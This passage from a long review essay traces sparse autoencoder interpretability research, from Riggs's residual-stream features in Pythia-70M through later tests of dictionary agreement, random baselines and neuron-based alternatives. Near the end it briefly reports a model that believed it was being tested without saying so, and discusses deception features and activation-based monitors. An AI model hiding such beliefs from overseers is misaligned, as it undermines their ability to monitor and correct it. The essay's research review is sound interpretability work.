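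At four points during training, Anthropic also looked for dead features, meaning dictionary entries that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps. The team reset each one to match an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly, to give it another chance to learn something. In the main dictionary, only 168 of the 4,096 features ended up dead, and the team set aside another 292 that were extremely rare and behaved oddly. Cunningham and colleagues did not reset dead entries. In some of their MLP dictionaries with twice as many entries as neurons, fewer than half the entries were active enough to score.

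The last big difference was that Anthropic let the encoder and decoder have separate weights. Several features for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, had similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions differed more, which helped the autoencoder distinguish them. In the discussion below the comparison, Huben pointed out that shared weights have an advantage for ablation, because subtracting a feature's contribution also turns off its detector, which separate weights don't guarantee.

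Anthropic's tests were stricter than Riggs's. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, the team could identify Arabic-script tokens by their characters and count them. These made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. That share rose from 25% at the lowest activation strengths to 98% above a strength of 5. When the team held the feature at its maximum and gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, the model continued in Arabic script. Riggs had published neither kind of evidence for the German feature, and characters alone would not have been enough to identify German text.

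To find out whether the typical feature was interpretable, Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples he saw covered the full range of activation strengths, as Riggs's "uniform examples" had. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. Features also did better in an automated test, in which Anthropic's model Claude read an explanation of a feature or neuron and judged whether that feature or neuron promotes a particular token. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

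The main dictionary's reconstruction preserved 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP normally provides. The team calculated this by measuring the loss with the original activations, with the reconstruction, and with the MLP's activations set to zero. The result can't be compared with the rise in perplexity from 25 to 40, because Cunningham and colleagues gave no corresponding loss for a model with the layer removed. The team also warned that removing the MLP is a very weak baseline, and that a new transformer with a small MLP can reach similar percentages.

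Some of the features resembled Riggs's. Bricken and colleagues mention a German feature and several for Title Case, and in a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda reported a Title Case feature in a different one-layer model. These features are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run. But Pythia and Anthropic's transformer were both trained on the Pile, so some of the resemblance could come from their shared training text. Anthropic tested this possibility with a control on a randomised transformer.

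Like Riggs, the team found many features that responded to a single token. They thought these were strange in an MLP, since a model can learn which token tends to follow another without using its MLP. Their explanation was that a small dictionary combines many features for the same token in different contexts into one. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for "the". This may partly explain Riggs's single-word features too, but a simpler explanation is that the residual stream already contains the token's embedding.

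The splitting also makes feature counts hard to interpret. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Riggs's "3k+" therefore depended partly on the dictionary sizes he chose, and a larger dictionary could have produced a higher count without revealing anything entirely new about the model.

### How far the post influenced the papers

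Cunningham wrote in a July post that Riggs's findings were the reason for wanting a numerical test. Riggs then helped write the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which used the same model and the same kinds of ablation as Riggs's post. The paper does not cite *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*. Its discussion of related work names Conjecture's interim report as the paper's motivation.

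Anthropic's paper, by Bricken and colleagues, cites the post and gives its author as Smith. The workshop listing for Cunningham and colleagues' paper also names Riggs as Logan Smith. Bricken and colleagues describe how he extended his MLP work to the residual stream, and they treat his results as a sign that their own findings might hold in models with more than one layer. This was generous, because the post had no baselines, though Cunningham and colleagues had supplied some with their scores by October.

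None of this shows that the post shaped Anthropic's method. Bricken and colleagues describe the posts from Conjecture and Riggs's group as independent responses to *Toy Models of Superposition*, and as parallel to their own investigation. They credit Sharkey and his coauthors with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was trying them as one of several approaches. Huben thought both teams had followed Conjecture's lead, but did not know how directly Conjecture's work had inspired Anthropic.

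The two groups were in contact. Bricken had replicated Conjecture's toy experiments by June, and Anthropic thanked Riggs, Cunningham, Huben and Aidan Ewart in its paper for detailed comments. The projects can fairly be described as starting independently, but each group knew about the other's work by the time the papers appeared. Cunningham later worked with the Anthropic team and coauthored a note on training dictionaries in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025).

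## What later research says about features of this kind

Riggs used max cosine similarity (MCS) to pick out real features and read examples to decide what those features meant. Later researchers tested both methods, mostly on larger models and with newer kinds of autoencoder. They also tested whether such features help people detect or control a model's behavior. Riggs would need features that do this to specify traits like honesty.

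### Agreement between dictionaries

The case for MCS assumes that separately trained autoencoders will agree on true features more often than on errors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how often such autoencoders learn the same features. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

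MCS allows several features in one dictionary to have the same closest match in the other. Paulo and Belrose instead matched the features one-to-one, choosing the pairs that maximized the average similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

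Only 42% of the features passed. The share was essentially the same with MCS instead of the one-to-one pairing, so the result applies to Riggs's measure too. An earlier write-up on EleutherAI's blog gave 53% for the same layer and dictionary size. The share was 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, a much larger model.

Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of features without a match. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary still had no match in the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so some features might stay unmatched however many autoencoders someone trained.

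Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given this explanation, a language model could identify texts that activated the feature, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The feature's partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words, often in foreign languages. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for the contrast, and shared features did score higher on average. Still, the result fits Riggs's observation that MLP features with a low MCS can be meaningful.

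Riggs's dictionaries may have agreed with each other more than these did. The 42% comes from TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Agreement was higher for autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, the kind Riggs used, and for smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which more than 90% of features matched under those conditions. But agreement also grew with training time, and Riggs's group trained on far less data.

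Even good agreement would not show that the dictionaries are right. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated Conjecture's experiment with artificial data under harder conditions. They packed 3,200 true directions into 100 dimensions, a ratio of 32 to 1, compared with Conjecture's 2 to 1. About 20 directions were active at a time, and the autoencoders had the correct dictionary size and sparsity from the start.

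When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the reconstructions captured 71% of the variance in the data. But three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Dictionaries that all find the same common features will have high MCS scores for those features while missing most of the rest. Nobody knows whether real activations are this crowded, and Riggs's design was not among the four, but he had conceded the same bias towards common features in the comments.

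### Readable features in random models

A feature can be easy to explain even if the model has learned nothing. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a one-layer transformer with random weights, and many of the autoencoder's features responded to single tokens. Heap, Lawson and colleagues report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that automated scores distinguished that random model from a trained one. They extended the test to the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

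They randomised each model in several ways. One version had random numbers for every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another kept the trained embeddings and output matrix and randomised everything in between. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so "dog" had a different embedding at each occurrence.

A language model wrote explanations for 100 features from each autoencoder. It then read texts with some tokens marked and judged whether those tokens activate the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In Pythia-70M, the model Riggs used, the randomised versions scored relatively low. That is somewhat reassuring about the post's features, although these dictionaries were sixteen times larger than his and used TopK.

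The features differed more than the scores did. In randomised models, they tended to activate on only one or a few tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, a trend that the randomised models didn't show.

Random layers can produce single-token features because they process the same token in much the same way each time, and its embedding stays in the residual stream, where an autoencoder can find it. Most of the features in Riggs's post were single-token features, and an autoencoder would probably find many of them in a Pythia-70M with untrained layers. Features for pairs such as "not" and "'t" would need trained embeddings, since random embeddings would not make related tokens similar.

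Some of the output effects might also remain, because trained embeddings and a trained output matrix could together produce much of the "On" feature's logit-lens list even if the layers between them were random.

Riggs's last-name feature is better supported. Sensitivity to context is weak evidence by itself, because attention with random weights also mixes earlier tokens into later ones. But random mixing is unlikely to produce a direction that responds to a first name before a surname and also favours the tokens that follow surnames. The Title Case feature has similar support from its effect on " Of", because a model with random weights makes essentially random predictions and has no learned predictions about titles to disrupt.

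Tests with human-labelled concepts distinguish trained from random models more clearly than automated scores do. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, compared autoencoders on a trained and a randomly initialised Pythia-1B. The trained model's features were significantly better on most of the labelled tests but only slightly better on automated scores. The random model's features did better on one labelled test, which checks whether changing a few features affects one concept without affecting others. A classifier that read the residual stream directly reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so random layers preserve a good deal of information about a text.

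Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They worked mainly on the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in one version and the encoder directions in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point had to stay at least 0.8.

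The soft-frozen autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language Parisians speak. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures don't prove that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

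That conclusion is fair, but the soft-frozen directions are not fully random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length 0.6. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a learned part of 0.6 is large enough to capture something specific. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse. Their reconstructions captured about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal autoencoder, and with frozen decoders the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

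The study also gives a reason to be cautious about hand-picked examples. Among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with any given concept by chance. Riggs also hand-picked his examples, though from far fewer features.

### Sentence position and outlier dimensions

Riggs offered only a conjecture about his first-sentence feature, that it corresponds to the few coordinates with extremely large values known as outlier dimensions.

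Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Such dense features fit badly with the assumption of sparsity, and researchers had wondered whether they were artifacts of training. The team removed these features' directions from the activations at layer 25. A new autoencoder trained on what was left learned almost no dense features. Removing the same number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the density seems to come from the residual stream itself.

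Some dense features tracked position. The researchers measured the residual stream along each feature's direction in 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens and correlated the result with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Features that tracked position within a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while those that tracked position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. The paragraph features ignored line breaks that the researchers inserted purely as formatting, so they seem to track real paragraphs.

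This makes it more plausible that Riggs's feature tracked position, since he was looking at an early layer. It may also explain why the feature matches so well between dictionaries, since leaving out a direction that is strong on a large share of tokens would greatly increase any autoencoder's reconstruction error.

Later research doesn't confirm Riggs's conjecture. The sentence features in Gemma follow position in every sentence, and Sun and colleagues don't define any of their categories by outlier coordinates. Cunningham and colleagues did find a feature in a Pythia dictionary devoted to one unusually large coordinate, which gives some support to half of the idea. It remains to check whether the first-sentence feature points mainly along such a coordinate, and whether the coordinate becomes large on the same tokens.

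Sun and colleagues found another group of dense features whose meaning seems to change from text to text, which is a problem for the whole approach. Dense features often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

The researchers steered the model along such directions and asked a language model which side of the pair each continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs that steered best, the judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when it compared the continuation with examples from the same text, and in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. The directions' meaning may change from text to text, but the researchers could not rule out that it is constant and too abstract to name. In either case, collecting examples from many texts, as Riggs did, would not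 give a feature like this a usable label.

### Detecting and steering traits

In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with Cunningham now a coauthor, and Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. Both models were in public use. The best-known feature from Claude responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic also reported features related to deception, but warned that a model needs some representation of lying just to understand text about it. The same warning would apply to an "honesty" feature.

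Researchers then compared the features with simpler tools, such as linear probes and steering vectors. A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. A steering vector can be just the difference between the average activations for two such sets of examples. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering and at detecting concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks the same year.

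By December 2025, that team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems whose solutions they can test directly, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

These results weaken Riggs's second aim more than his first. Someone who wants to specify honesty can usually write down examples of it and build a probe or steering vector directly from them. A dictionary helps only if the autoencoder learned a feature for the trait, which is less likely for rare traits because autoencoders are biased towards common features. Dictionaries still have an advantage when nobody knows what to look for, because they don't need labels.

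It is also hard to tell from a feature's label whether the feature can be used to steer the model. In Anthropic's May 2026 updates, Purvi Goel and colleagues reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it can. The output tokens that one feature made more likely suggested that it represented "green", but its connections showed that it was used for web colour codes. Riggs labelled several features partly from the tokens they made more likely, so some of his labels could be wrong in the same way.

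### The return to neurons

Since early 2026, several groups have argued that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and used these neurons to trace how a model produces an answer.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, a language model could distinguish passages that strongly activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

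The sparsity result depends on how one counts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token when each was allowed the same rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, so a person following every step of a prediction would have more to read in the larger model. Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched in the Qwen model. Counting it raises the share kept under their rule from about 8% to about 18%.

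In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that few neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Unlike the logit lens, this method takes the later layers into account. Anthropic explained in October that it estimates how a small change at one layer would carry through the later ones, averaged over many token positions.

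A neuron's output is also a direction in the space that Riggs studied. In Pythia-70M, three MLPs write to the stream before the point where he collected his activations. Their neurons provide 6,144 directions with no further training, three times as many as his main dictionary had. These directions can't replace the dictionary entirely, because the stream also contains embeddings and the output of attention, and the "[word] and [word]" feature depends on the latter.

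In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness they share with autoencoder features.

### Anthropic's priorities in late 2026

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellows program introduced a "turn-averaged" version and called the method a valuable tool. But there are now alternatives that don't involve learning a dictionary of features.

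Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, kept reconstruction but replaced the list of features with text. One language model describes an activation vector in words, another tries to rebuild the vector from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the descriptions to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This is closer to Riggs's interest in deception than any feature in his post, although it detects a hidden belief rather than specifying a trait. Training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

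In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-term aim of decomposing models into parts and explaining how the parts work together. A complete account had proved difficult, and safety work had become more urgent as models did more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team now favours research that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
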